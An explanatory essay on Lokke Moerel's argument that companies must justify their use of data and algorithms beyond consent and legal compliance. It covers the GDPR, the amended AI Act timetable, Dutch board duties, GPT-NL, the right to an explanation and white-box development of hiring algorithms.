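# Lokke Moerel on corporate digital responsibility and board-level governance of algorithms

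## Who Lokke Moerel is and the rules her argument starts from

Lokke Moerel is a Dutch technology lawyer and a professor of global ICT (information and communication technology) law at Tilburg University. She advises companies and public bodies on data and artificial intelligence, and she writes about what a company owes to the people whose data it uses. That subject is part of corporate digital responsibility (CDR), the values and norms by which a company governs its use of data and digital technology. CDR is modeled on corporate social responsibility.

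Moerel starts from the claim that obeying the law is a minimum. A company can give every notice and obtain every consent the law requires and still use data in a way it should not. It therefore also has to judge whether the use is right, which is the subject of data ethics. When an algorithm makes decisions about people, the company must know the rules behind the decisions and be able to justify them. Because such choices affect strategy and risk, the directors are also responsible for them.

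The first two steps are clearly hers. In *Commoditization of Data is the Problem, Not the Solution*, Moerel and Lyon criticize companies for treating notice and consent as a formality without asking whether a use of data is legitimate. In *Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, Moerel and Storm (2018) hold that a company must ultimately justify the criteria its algorithms apply. Neither text sets out duties for directors. The step from the company's duty to the board's rests on company law. A company acts through its board, so the board is responsible for meeting the company's duties.

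### Career and posts

According to the CV in European Forum Alpbach's *Ph.D. Lokke MOEREL*, Moerel worked at the Dutch law firm De Brauw Blackstone Westbroek from 1989 to 2015, as a partner from 1998. She is now Senior Of Counsel in the Amsterdam office of Morrison Foerster, an American firm. Her early specialism was binding corporate rules, the data protection rules that a multinational writes for itself and submits to regulators for approval. According to Tilburg University, from 2004 she led a working group of chief privacy officers who developed a set of these rules in consultation with the Dutch data protection authority. She published a book on the subject in 2012. Her later argument is already visible in this work, since a company adopts binding corporate rules for itself and then has to defend them to an outsider.

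At Tilburg she is co-academic director of AI & Law, a programme for working professionals. In it she teaches algorithmic accountability, which is the duty to report and justify decisions that algorithms make and to reduce the harm they do. ONE Conference's speaker profile, *Lokke Moerel*, lists two of her sessions. One is on ten steps for "white box development", which means building an algorithm so that people can know, check and justify its decision rules. The other is titled "Where ethics meets Data Protection".

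Moerel has sat on the Dutch Cyber Security Council, which advises the cabinet, since March 2015. *Lokke Moerel*, Morrison Foerster's own profile of her, also lists seats on the committee that monitors the Dutch Corporate Governance Code, the strategic advisory board of the Netherlands AI Coalition and the supervisory board of the Dutch Security TechFund. She is also lead adviser to GPT-NL, a Dutch project to build a large language model in line with European law.

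CPDP's *Lokke Moerel*, a profile from a European data protection conference, describes her as someone whom "regulators and global tech companies alike" consult, and IAPP's *Lokke Moerel*, from the professional association for privacy specialists, mentions her work with "large US tech giants". She has therefore seen from the inside how companies build and buy algorithmic systems, which many academic critics have not. But companies also pay for her advice, and parts of her argument suit them. If consent is a poor safeguard and a company may rely on its own assessment of fairness instead, it has to ask people for permission less often. Other parts suit advisers, because a duty to document and justify decision rules creates a lot of legal work. These interests don't refute her argument, but they are a reason to separate what the law already requires from what she thinks companies ought to do.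 The rest of this section sets out what the law requires.

### The GDPR and the job applicant

Suppose a Dutch listed company receives thousands of job applications a year and buys software trained on the records of past hires. The software scores every applicant, a recruiter sees the highest scorers, and everyone else gets a rejection by e-mail.

A CV consists almost entirely of personal data, so the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018, covers the whole process. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, which here is the employer. A software vendor that handles the data only on the employer's instructions is a processor and has lighter duties. The employer remains responsible even if it buys the tool instead of building it.

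A controller needs a legal ground for every use of personal data. The GDPR contains six, of which two matter for Moerel's argument:

- **Consent** has to be free, specific, informed and unambiguous, and a person can withdraw it at any time. An applicant who suspects that refusing means losing the job is hardly choosing freely, so consent is a shaky ground for an employer.
- **Legitimate interest** requires no permission. The employer names an interest (filling vacancies with suitable people), shows that it needs these data to pursue it, and weighs that interest against the interests and rights of the applicants. If theirs weigh more, the ground fails.

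Individuals decide for themselves whether to consent, but a company relying on legitimate interest makes the judgement itself and has to defend it later to the applicant or a regulator. A legitimate interest is never enough on its own for special-category data, such as data on ethnicity, religion or health.

A controller that has a legal ground for processing data must also respect a set of general principles. One is fairness, which the GDPR does not define. Another is accountability, which means the controller must be able to demonstrate that it complies with the other principles. Moerel and Storm base their argument on these two principles together. Suppose an employer's software has found that past employees from certain neighbourhoods left sooner, and it marks down applicants from those neighbourhoods. Neighbourhood is often a stand-in for race. On their reading, the employer must be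 able to show that the correlation is relevant to the job and does not discriminate, even if no applicant complains. The text of the GDPR requires a controller to demonstrate compliance. Reading this as a duty to justify the decision rules themselves is an interpretation, though a natural one, since fairness is among the things the controller must demonstrate.

Article 22 of the GDPR adds stricter rules for decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example, and the automatic rejection e-mails fit it well. A company may take such decisions only where they are necessary for a contract with the person, where EU or national law authorises them, or where the person has given explicit consent. Legitimate interest is not one of these grounds, so an employer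 that can rely on it to process CVs cannot rely on it to reject people automatically.

Even in the permitted cases, the company must give the applicant safeguards. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the applicant has at least the right to have a human step in, to give their own view and to contest the outcome. Lawyers dispute whether there is also a right to an explanation. Article 22 does not apply if a recruiter with the time and authority to overrule the score looks at each file before a rejection goes out, but it still applies if the recruiter merely clicks the rejections through. The fairness and accountability principles apply in both cases.

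### The AI Act and its timetable

The GDPR regulates personal data, while the AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems according to their risk. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, distinguishes four risk levels. The highest covers nine practices that the EU bans, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. High-risk systems are lawful but carry heavy duties because they can seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights. Limited-risk systems mainly carry transparency duties, such as making sure people know they are chatting with a machine. All other systems carry minimal risk and almost no new duties.

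The European Commission gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use. Employment is one of the fields in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, along with education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. A tool in a listed field does not count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, but its provider must document why. This exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, such as a tool that scores applicants on their personal characteristics.

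A company's duties under the Act depend on its role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority in the course of its work. In the example, the vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks, control the quality of the training data, draw up technical documentation and put the system through a conformity assessment before sale. The deployer must follow the system's instructions for use, arrange human oversight, monitor its performance and keep its logs. An employer that puts its own name on the tool, or substantially modifies it, becomes a provider.

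The AI Act places most of the obligations on the vendor, whereas the GDPR places most of them on the employer, as controller, and fewer on the vendor. An employer that buys a certified product still has its GDPR obligations, which it could easily overlook if it read only the AI Act.

Most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act on 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July, days before those duties were due to start. The new timetable is as follows.

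| Applies from | Rules | Meaning for the screening company |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans; AI literacy | It may not use a banned practice, and must support its staff in learning about AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models; most rules on governance and penalties | Few direct duties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency | An interview chatbot must be recognisable as AI |
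| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child abuse material; marking duty for older content generators | None for the scoring tool |
| 2 December 2027 (before the change: 2 August 2026) | High-risk systems under Annex III | The main duties for the scoring tool |
| 2 August 2028 (before the change: 2 August 2027) | High-risk systems in regulated products | None |

In December 2026, the bans, the literacy duty and the transparency duties apply, but the rules that would affect applicant screening most are a year away. The law firm COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) warns that the transparency duties are easy to overlook in the news of a postponement. The delay came mainly because the technical standards companies were to follow to show compliance were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October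 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026.

A less conspicuous provision, the amended Article 111, may matter more than the delay. It applies the Act to high-risk systems already on the market before the starting date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The preamble to the European Union's amending regulation extends this exemption to later copies of the same type and model. A vendor that launches a screening tool in 2026 and doesn't significantly change its design could keep selling it after December 2027 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but a private employer's tool has no such deadline. The GDPR will remain the main law for these tools, so an argument that Moerel and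 Storm made in 2018 will stay relevant for longer than one might have expected.

The same regulation also softened the literacy duty and widened an exception for checking bias. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they do not have to guarantee any particular level. To find out whether a tool disadvantages an ethnic minority, a company usually needs to know who belongs to it, and that is special-category data. Deployers as well as providers may now use such data for this purpose where it is strictly necessary and no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would do. They must protect the data, keep them from other parties and delete them once they have corrected the bias. The exception allows the employer to check for bias but does not require it.

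### Two boards and a code

Both regulations place their duties on organisations, and company law determines who inside the organisation has to act. Dutch companies usually have two boards, though the law also allows a single board with executive and non-executive directors. The management board runs the company and sets its strategy. The supervisory board oversees and advises the management board, and its members take no part in daily management. Nobody can sit on both. Both boards must serve the interests of the company and its business, which are broader than the interests of the shareholders.

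Cremers, Kersten and van der Wegen (2026) write in *Corporate Governance 2026* that Dutch company law doesn't require an AI committee or an AI officer on the board, so oversight of AI follows the ordinary division of tasks. In the example, the management board is accountable for the decision to let software sort applicants and for controlling the risks. The supervisory board has to satisfy itself that those controls work.

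Listed companies also fall under the Dutch Corporate Governance Code, a code of conduct on matters such as risk management and the composition of boards. Under its "apply or explain" rule, a company must report each year whether it applies the Code's provisions and give reasons for any departure. A departure with a good explanation is consistent with the Code, and shareholders are the main judges of whether the explanation is good. This approach allows the Code to contain norms that would be too open-ended for a statute, and it forces a board to put its reasons in writing. The GDPR and the AI Act offer no such choice. The screening company can use its annual report to explain why it departs from a Code provision on internal audit, but an explanation would not make it lawful to reject applicants by machine in breach of Article 22 of the GDPR.

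## Why legal compliance and consent are not enough

### The case against data dividends

A data dividend is a payment to people for the use of their personal data. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed one in 2019 so that residents would share in the wealth that technology companies earn from their data. Moerel argued against such payments in a 2022 interview with Innopay, a Dutch consultancy, and Morrison & Foerster's *Companies Must Contribute to a Digitally Sustainable Society* quotes the core of her argument. Innopay itself held nearly the opposite view, quoted in Holland FinTech (2021), that every digital interaction should become a transaction in which people provide data and get something in return.

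Her argument has four steps:

1. A company cannot put a misleading advertisement right by getting consumers to consent to it.
2. An unfair use of data is wrong in the same way, so consent does not put that right either.
3. If the company earns money from the unfair use, giving consumers a share of it only keeps the practice going.
4. The company itself must therefore make sure that it uses data fairly, whatever people have agreed to or received.

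The conclusion about companies comes from the law firm's headline. The words it quotes from Moerel stop at the point about sharing revenue.

The advertising example works because people who don't know the truth cannot agree to being misled about it. The analogy holds for discrimination and manipulation. For example, asking first doesn't help when an employer scores applicants on a stand-in for race. But in many ordinary cases, the only thing wrong with a use of data is that nobody asked. A shop that sends its customers an unwanted newsletter could solve the problem by asking first.

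One objection to the claim that sharing revenue sustains the practice is that companies will probably collect less data if they have to pay for it. Moerel and Lyon, who made the advertising argument in almost the same words about two years earlier, point out that the payments would be tiny. They cite an estimate that each Twitter user would get about $2.83 if the company handed over its revenue (the sum fits one quarter's revenue, not a year's). But a payment too small for users to notice could still take everything the company earns, which would strongly deter it from collecting data.

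Moerel and Lyon's better argument is that the price of data may have little to do with the harm a person could suffer. California's privacy law ties financial incentives to the data's value to the business. An e-mail address is worth little and reveals little on its own, but together with a password it is highly sensitive, because people reuse the same combination elsewhere. People who need the money would also be the first to sell their data, so privacy would become a luxury. Moerel and Lyon write that a society may still decide to share out the profits of the data economy, as long as it treats this as economic policy and not as privacy protection.

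### Where her criticism of consent comes from

Moerel had made most of the case against consent by 2016, in a long advisory report for the Dutch lawyers' association written with Corien Prins, then dean of the law faculty at Tilburg. Moerel and Prins (2016) begin the report, *Privacy voor de homo digitalis* ("Privacy for homo digitalis"), with an app that predicts from your movements and calling patterns whether you are about to get the flu. Many people would distrust the app if a company sold it but welcome it if the World Health Organization used it to contain an epidemic. The data and the purpose are the same in both cases, but the processing serves a different interest, and Moerel and Prins think the law should consider that interest.

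They therefore proposed to make legitimate interest the only legal ground on which private companies could handle personal data, from collection to destruction. Consent would become one factor in the weighing of interests, along with the company's power over the person and the consequences for that person. Asking for consent would never be enough on its own, though it could complete a justification. The GDPR, which the EU adopted the same year, kept consent as a separate ground.

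Companies could use the greater freedom to process more data, but Moerel and Prins argue that the test could also lead to less processing, or none, because a company would have to show that its interest justified each step. The outcome depends on who applies the test and how strictly, since a company that weighs its own interest against other people's has a reason to favour its own.

In their 2016 report, Moerel and Prins also limit the advertising analogy by arguing that the law should be stricter about data than about advertising. Some American lawyers want to leave data collection unrestricted and punish only misuse, much as the law lets anyone advertise and punishes those who mislead. Moerel and Prins see merit in this approach but reject it because governments and companies would then gather everything in case it proved useful later.

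Moerel and Lyon later gave more reasons to distrust consent. Data processing has become too complicated for a privacy policy to explain. People who must make choices everywhere cannot concentrate on the ones that matter to them. Companies also design their screens to encourage consent, for instance by making the button they prefer blue and the other one gray. These points are persuasive and fairly modest, but Moerel and Lyon go further when they quote the historian Yuval Noah Harari on customers and voters who "never make free choices". If true, that claim would undermine contracts and elections as much as cookie banners, and their case against relying on consent doesn't depend on it.

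### Ethics or enforcement?

Misleading advertising is already illegal in the EU, and the GDPR requires companies to process data fairly. Moerel's example therefore shows that consent cannot waive a legal prohibition, but not that companies need ethics in addition to law. A critic could accept everything she says about consent and conclude that regulators should enforce existing rules.

Moerel and Lyon write that before the GDPR, many people blamed poor compliance on weak enforcement and expected higher fines to fix it. Regulators got the power to impose those fines, and not much changed. But Moerel and Lyon were writing only about two years after the GDPR began to apply, and regulators don't necessarily use the powers they have, so weak enforcement could still explain much of what they saw.

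The GDPR does not define fairness. A company has to decide whether a particular use of data is fair before it launches the product, but a regulator or court may rule on that use only years later, if at all. The company therefore has to make its own ethical judgement.

Suppose a car insurer sets premiums by monitoring how people drive, explains exactly what it records, and gets every customer's agreement. Moerel and Lyon cite the writer Evgeny Morozov's warning that people on a tight budget may be unable to afford a policy without monitoring. Nobody has deceived them, and no rule plainly forbids the product, but it is reasonable to ask whether the offer is fair.

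This reply saves the argument but weakens the case for a duty beyond the law. If ethics is how a company works out what an open legal norm demands, Moerel's argument depends more on a demanding reading of the law than on such a duty. Moerel and Lyon's conclusion supports this reading, since they want legislation to determine what is permissible again and society to have the difficult discussion about where the red lines lie.

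Other opponents of data markets propose different remedies. In *Beyond Data Ownership*, Cofone argues that ownership cannot protect people and that privacy statutes should let them sue over privacy harm. The online magazine Phenomenal World (2020) published a case for governing data through collective democratic institutions instead of individual payments. So the failure of consent and payment doesn't by itself make the company the right judge. The strongest reason for giving it that role is the practical one that it decides before courts and parliaments do.

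### Data ethics, CSR and CDR

Management scholars study the way a company organises such judgements under the heading of CDR. Lobschat, Mueller and colleagues (2021), in *Corporate digital responsibility*, distinguish four processes that a company's shared values and norms should guide. For the employer that screens job applicants with software, these are:

- **Creating technology and capturing data.** The employer or its vendor decides which records of past hires to train on, and whether applicants would expect that use.
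- **Operation and decision-making.** Recruiters decide how much weight a score gets and when to overrule it.
- **Inspection and impact assessment.** Someone checks whom the tool rejects and whether it harms a particular group.
- **Refinement.** The employer corrects the tool or the data, or stops using them.

Data ethics is about whether the use of data in each process is right. CDR also covers how the company handles that question, including who asks it and what happens after a bad answer. It extends to matters that data ethics usually leaves out, such as electronic waste. Hiring is a standard example in this literature. Schrödter (2026), in *Corporate Digital Responsibility*, lists it among the challenges that digital technology creates for companies, because companies have to balance efficiency against the risk of discrimination.

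Corporate social responsibility (CSR) is the older and wider idea that companies should consider their effect on society beyond what the law demands. Whether CDR is a branch of CSR is disputed. Van der Merwe and Al Achkar (2022), in *Data responsibility, corporate social responsibility, and corporate digital responsibility*, treat the two as separate but overlapping, because of the scale of the digital transformation and the power it gives companies. They also fear that CDR will fail, just as, in their view, voluntary CSR failed to protect the climate.

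Moerel does not use the term CDR in any of the texts discussed here. With Lyon she writes about the "ethical use of data" and contrasts what is legal with what is legitimate. Her firm's summary of the Innopay interview refers to fair use of data and a digitally sustainable society. Morrison & Foerster's *The Impact of IR4 on Corporate Governance of Listed Companies*, an abstract of a chapter she wrote, mentions "new ethical dilemmas" and includes the question of how companies can avoid big tech's mistakes.

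The firm prefers the term "responsible tech", which Morrison & Foerster (2023) placed within CSR in an unsigned client alert. Moerel has discussed responsible innovation on the firm's podcast, and Morrison & Foerster's *Episode 9* lists her on the firm's environmental, social and governance steering committee. CDR is thus a fair description of her subject, although it is a term used by others.

### What an ethics board can do

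Some companies leave part of the judgment to an ethics board, and they usually choose its members. Engineers, lawyers and privacy officers know the products but depend on the company for their careers. Academics and people from civil society are more independent, but they see only what the company shows them.

Most such boards only advise. A company could promise not to launch a product without the panel's approval, but in a Dutch company the management board would remain responsible for the decision and could normally withdraw its own promise. It therefore matters whom the panel reports to. If it reports to the head of the product team, its objections may go no further. If it also reports to the supervisory board, the management board at least has to explain why it went ahead.

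No statement by Moerel on ethics boards is easy to find, but her argument suggests a limited role for them. If the company has to justify its use of data, it can take an ethics board's advice but cannot hand over the responsibility.

In late March 2019, Google announced an external council of eight people to advise it on the ethics of AI. Thousands of employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another appointee declined the seat. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, little more than a week after announcing it and before it could give any advice. The episode shows that a company that picks its own critics has to defend each choice to its staff and the public, though it is little evidence of whether outside advice works.

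Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts, has lasted much longer. The company has committed to follow the board's rulings on individual posts, but not its recommendations on general policy, which matter more. Van der Merwe and Al Achkar repeat the criticism that the board has no power, and they overstate it when they write that the company can ignore its rulings.

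In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hate speech and announced the end of its American fact-checking programme. In April its Oversight Board criticised the company for announcing the changes hastily and for publishing nothing about any prior review of their effect on human rights. The board could recommend that Meta assess the effects, but it had no power to suspend the changes. An employer would have the same problem if its rule for scoring job applicants were unfair and its ethics board could only comment on individual rejections.

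### Does voluntary ethics keep the law away?

Critics of ethics boards and CDR often suspect that companies adopt them to avoid regulation, a practice known as ethics washing. Van der Merwe and Al Achkar describe how a company can adopt principles and perhaps a panel, show them to legislators as proof of good behaviour, and argue that a law is unnecessary or should follow what the company already does. They suggest looking for gaps between a company's stated principles and its lobbying. This test is useful because a company that publishes a fairness code while lobbying against a fairness rule shows that it places little value on the code.

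The objection applies less to Moerel's own position than to what a company might do with her argument. She and Lyon ask for firmer legal limits, and regulators can already enforce the duty of fairness she relies on. But managers could adopt her argument for relying less on consent and ignore the red lines. Unless someone outside the company can check its assessment of fairness, the people whose data it uses may have less protection than a consent form gave them.

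Van der Merwe and Al Achkar also conclude more broadly that CSR and CDR mechanisms are not adequate for managing data responsibility. They point to the dispute in early 2021 over an Australian law that would make Google and Facebook pay news publishers. Both companies threatened to limit their services there before reaching settlements. Microsoft supported the government, seeing a chance to gain market share from Google. Commercial interest explains each company's behaviour better than its principles do.

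The article is a commentary with short case studies and no data of its own, so it gives reasons to expect voluntary mechanisms to fail but doesn't measure how often they do. It calls for stronger enforcement and accountability, with responsibility for data at the core of the business, but not for abandoning CDR. A defender of CDR can accept all of this. The law would set the limits, and companies would use CDR to stay within them and to decide the cases the law leaves open.

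### GPT-NL as a test case

We can compare Moerel's argument with GPT-NL, a Dutch language model that she advises on and helped to shape. The research organisation TNO is building it with the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and research institutions, on a public budget of €13.5 million. TNO's progress report *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026) says the project could not have happened without Moerel's legal expertise, and also thanks Marijn Storm, her co-author from 2018.

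Most developers of language models train them on text from the open web. Open Future's *GPT-NL respects copyright* (2026), a critical analysis by Paul Keller, explains that GPT-NL uses only material it has positive authorisation to use: public-domain and openly licensed texts, government data, and copyrighted work under licence. The national library, KB, supplied copyright-free texts. TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025) announced that publishers would provide archives from over 30 news titles, which would roughly double the high-quality Dutch data.

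According to Keller, the project in principle avoids text crawled from the web. The corpus that Van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues describe in *GPT-NL Public Corpus* nevertheless includes curated material from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Both accounts can be true if the curated pages are openly licensed, as the corpus's permissive licence suggests.

The GPT-NL project pays suppliers of copyrighted work nothing in advance. In its slides, it promises the owners of the data 50% of the revenue from commercial licences and reserves the rest for continuing the project. Suppliers can also join a Content Board, which gives them a say in the model's future. Unlike members of an ethics board, its members have contracts with the project and provide something it needs.

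Moerel's role as an adviser to GPT-NL, which pays for data, appears consistent with her criticism of paying for data. Her objection concerns personal data, and TNO's *GPT-NL* says that the team removes or anonymises these before training. The project pays for copyrighted works, and copyright exists partly so that people can sell or license what they make. The publishers also agreed before the project used their archives, so they aren't receiving a share of the proceeds of an unfair practice. This is an inference. In the progress report, Moerel defends GPT-NL mainly as a way to make Europe less dependent on foreign technology.

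Consent works better here than on a website because the publishers negotiated together, through their trade association, and knew what they were selling. Even so, they cannot fully withdraw it. The team first planned to let suppliers leave whenever they wanted, but found that it could not retrain the model for every request. When a supplier withdraws now, either the team takes measures to keep its content out of the model's answers, or the supplier continues to receive payment until a new version appears. If well-advised publishers can't get their data out of a trained model, an individual who clicked "agree" has little chance of doing so.

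It is uncertain whether the publishers will earn anything. Keller compared GPT-NL's results on four Dutch benchmarks with those of Apertus, a smaller Swiss model. Its developers trained it on web data after removing material whose owners had objected. Apertus did better on all four benchmarks, and GPT-NL scored barely above random guessing on factual knowledge. The GPT-NL figures date from late 2025, before the final training stage, and the two models differ in more than their data sources. Keller still concludes that half the revenue of a model that cannot compete may be "50% of next to nothing". It is also unclear whether the journalists who wrote the articles will get a share.

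GPT-NL is weaker evidence for companies than for public bodies. It shows that a developer can obtain a large collection of text with permission, but the project had a subsidy and no shareholders. A listed company would have to explain to investors why it turned down data it could legally use and risked a weaker product.

The people who appear in the news archives come closest to the individuals Moerel writes about. They are not paid, and they were not asked to consent to the agreement with the publishers. Their protection comes from removing their personal data before training. Moerel argues for this kind of protection, and how well it works depends on how thoroughly the team removes the data.

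## How a company answers for decisions made by its algorithms

If consent cannot make an unfair use of data fair, the company has to defend the use as fair. In 2018, Moerel and Storm applied this idea to decisions that algorithms make about people. Lawyers were then arguing over how much the GDPR entitles a person to learn about such a decision. Moerel and Storm took a side but thought the argument missed a more important duty.

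### Information, explanation and justification

Their article distinguishes three things that a company owes. For an employer whose software rejects a job applicant, they would look like this:

- Information covers how the system works in general. The employer tells all applicants in advance that software will score them, what it takes into account and what a low score leads to.
- An explanation gives the reasons for one decision. The employer tells a rejected applicant that her short stays in earlier jobs lowered her score.
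- A justification shows that the employer may use the rule at all. Here it would have to show that short stays predict something important for this job, and that the rule doesn't unlawfully disadvantage, say, women who stopped working to have children.

A company can explain a decision clearly and still have no justification for it. In Moerel and Storm's example, the explanation is that the person belongs to a particular ethnic minority. This may be accurate, but the person can now contest the decision as discriminatory, and the company must stop using the rule unless it can show that the rule is lawful, which it rarely can. Article 22 of the GDPR also forbids automated decisions based on special-category data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for a substantial public interest.

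The GDPR's accountability principle requires a company to justify the decisions its algorithms make, and the company cannot excuse a decision by blaming the algorithm. Moerel and Storm warn in particular against relying too much on correlations without proven causality.

Gillis and Simons (2019), in *Explanation < Justification*, made a similar argument about the GDPR but paid more attention to who should receive the justification. In their view, a company is accountable only if it must justify its choices to someone who can oversee it and enforce the rules. A rejected applicant sees one decision and has little expertise, whereas a regulator can examine the whole system, including the commercial aims behind it. Moerel and Storm also expect regulators to investigate, but mainly after someone disputes a decision the company cannot defend. This is a weakness in practice, because applicants may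 be unable to see a pattern across thousands of rejections.

### The dispute over a right to an explanation

The three safeguards that Article 22(3) of the GDPR lists for automated decisions do not include an explanation, but Recital 71, a paragraph in the preamble, adds one. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that the GDPR therefore gives people only a limited right to information. Their argument is stronger because the preamble is not binding and because the legislators mentioned an explanation there but left it out of the article.

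Moerel and Storm reply that EU case law only prevents courts from using a preamble to contradict an article. Article 22(3) requires "at least" the three safeguards, so a fourth is compatible with it. This is correct, but a text that leaves room for more safeguards doesn't necessarily give anyone a right to a particular one. Their better argument, which they take from the Norwegian data protection authority, is that people need to understand a decision before they can use their rights against it.

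The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that practical argument in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had judged her insufficiently creditworthy. When she asked how the firm had reached this result, it invoked trade secrecy. The information it did give her suggested that her credit standing was very good, which did not explain the refusal.

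The Court found a "genuine right to an explanation" in Article 15(1)(h), the part of the right of access that covers the logic of automated decisions. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. A formula or a detailed account of every step isn't enough, because most people couldn't follow either. The company must explain the decision even if the process is complex. If it claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a general rule that put trade secrets ahead of the right of access.

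Moerel and Storm were therefore right about the result, but the Court of Justice of the European Union reached it differently. They treated the explanation as a safeguard that a company builds into its decisions under Article 22(3), whereas the Court derived it from a right that people exercise by asking. Under this ruling, an employer that automatically rejects 3,000 applicants doesn't have to send 3,000 explanations, but it must be able to give one to any applicant who requests it. The ruling lets people find out what the rule was, though the Court did not decide when a rule is justified.

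Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a separate right to ask a deployer for a clear explanation of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the high-risk uses in Annex III, including recruitment, if the decision significantly affects the person and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision doesn't have to be fully automated, so an applicant could use this right if a recruiter saw their low score and rejected them, even after considering the file carefully.

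It is less clear when people can use this right. The EU's amending regulation postponed the chapter on high-risk systems but not Article 86, which formally applies from 2 August 2026. But the provision that classifies recruitment software as high-risk applies only from December 2027, so the right may not cover any systems until then. The exemption for older systems is also broad enough to include Article 86, so applicants scored by an unchanged older tool may have only the GDPR to rely on.

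### White-box development, step by step

To inform people of its criteria, explain a decision or justify a rule, a company has to know something about how its algorithm decides. Moerel and Storm conclude that it needs white-box development. They admit that nobody has settled what this involves, and offer guidelines that amount to six steps:

1. Document the design before building anything. The company records what the system is for and how it will carry out the later checks. They add that these records also help it meet the GDPR's duty to assess the impact on data protection.
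2. Check the training data. The data must represent the people concerned and be accurate and up to date, and data from another context can mislead even when they are current. Most Dutch primary school teachers are women, so a model trained on the existing teachers would rate women as better candidates. Nothing in those data need be false. They record who has the job, which is a poor guide to who could do it.
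3. Choose the target variables in advance. In machine learning, this term usually means the outcome a model predicts, but the guidelines use it for any characteristic on which the company wants to select. A personality trait, for example, must matter enough to the job to justify its use.
4. Review the correlations the model has found. The company does this at set stages and removes those that disadvantage a group without justification. A variable that looked harmless at the start may turn out to be a stand-in for ethnicity.
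5. Look for ways of using the system that prevent discrimination. An employer could remove names, gender, schools and geographical details from CVs before it selects a pool of candidates.
6. Make the algorithm auditable, so that someone can check it afterwards. The guidelines give no details here. An employer that buys its software would have to secure access in the contract, because the vendor holds the model.

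The third step includes a "smell test", the guidelines' term for checking that a variable is intuitively relevant to the job. Suppose applicants who use a browser that didn't come with their computer, such as Firefox, turn out to perform better and stay longer. Moerel and Storm think an employer probably still couldn't use browser choice to select applicants. But intuition is unreliable. Someone could easily argue that installing Firefox shows initiative, and a degree from a prestigious university sounds relevant even if it mostly reflects family background. The smell test can rule out absurd criteria, but the employer needs the statistical review in the fourth step to catch criteria that only sound relevant.

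### Repairing a biased test score

The guidelines suggest several ways to change biased training data. A company can add more examples from an underrepresented group, reverse the recorded gender of some of the teachers, or repair a biased attribute, such as scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test. According to research that Moerel and Storm cite, SAT scores are often biased against women.

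The repair ranks men and women separately, divides each ranking into equal bands, and gives everyone in the same band the same median score. The numbers below are invented and cover six men and six women.

| Band within own group | Men's scores | Women's scores | New score for everyone in the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top third | 90, 80 | 80, 70 | 80 |
| Middle third | 70, 60 | 60, 50 | 60 |
| Bottom third | 50, 40 | 40, 30 | 40 |

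The four scores in the top band are 90, 80, 80 and 70, so the median is 80. If the employer invites everyone with at least 70 points, it invites three men and two women under the old scores, and two men and two women under the new ones.

The man who scored 70 now has 60 and loses his invitation, while the woman who scored 70 now has 80. If the test underrates women by ten points, this corrects an error. If the gap reflects a real difference in a skill the job needs, the employer has thrown away useful information and treated the man worse because of his sex. The employer can't tell which from the scores alone and needs other evidence, such as how well men and women with equal scores later do the work. The repair therefore needs a justification, as the original rule did.

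### Deleting group data or collecting it

The employer can make this repair only if it knows each person's gender. Yet the same guidelines also suggest removing gender, race, religion and sexual orientation from the data, along with close stand-ins such as neighbourhood or certain job titles.

In IAPP's *Algorithms can reduce discrimination but only with proper data*, Moerel argues that deletion does not work. The opinion piece is undated, but Tilburg University's *Top 10 Privacy Perspectives of 2018* (2018) lists it among that year's best in an entry for 19 December, so it appeared in the same year as the article with Storm. Without an exact date, it's hard to say whether she changed her mind or was more categorical when writing alone.

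In Moerel's teacher example, a model trained on past CVs can still learn to favour hobbies that are more common among women, even if the school removes gender from the CVs. Orchestras that hold auditions behind a screen hire more women, but software can pick up traces of gender in the rest of a CV. So a company must first collect data on people's groups, such as their gender, to detect the bias, and then use "adversarial training". In a common version, a second model tries to predict a person's group from the first model's output, and developers adjust the first model until the predictions fail.

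Moerel calls this the only solution, which is too strong. In the same piece she praises LinkedIn, which used a different method. It divided qualified candidates by gender, split each group into segments and combined the matching ones, such as the top five women and the top five men. She also attributes discrimination to biased data alone, although she recognises in her guidelines that a badly chosen selection criterion can cause it too. Partnership on AI's *Fairer algorithmic decision making and its consequences* warns that methods for removing bias often deal with only some of its forms.

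Her main point is still sound. Leaving out data on sex or race can make discrimination worse by making it harder to detect, as Williams, Brooks and Shmargad (2018) also argued in *How Algorithms Discriminate Based on Data They Lack*. A company can avoid much of the conflict with the guidelines by keeping ethnicity out of the model that scores applicants and holding it in a protected file, used only to compare results between groups.

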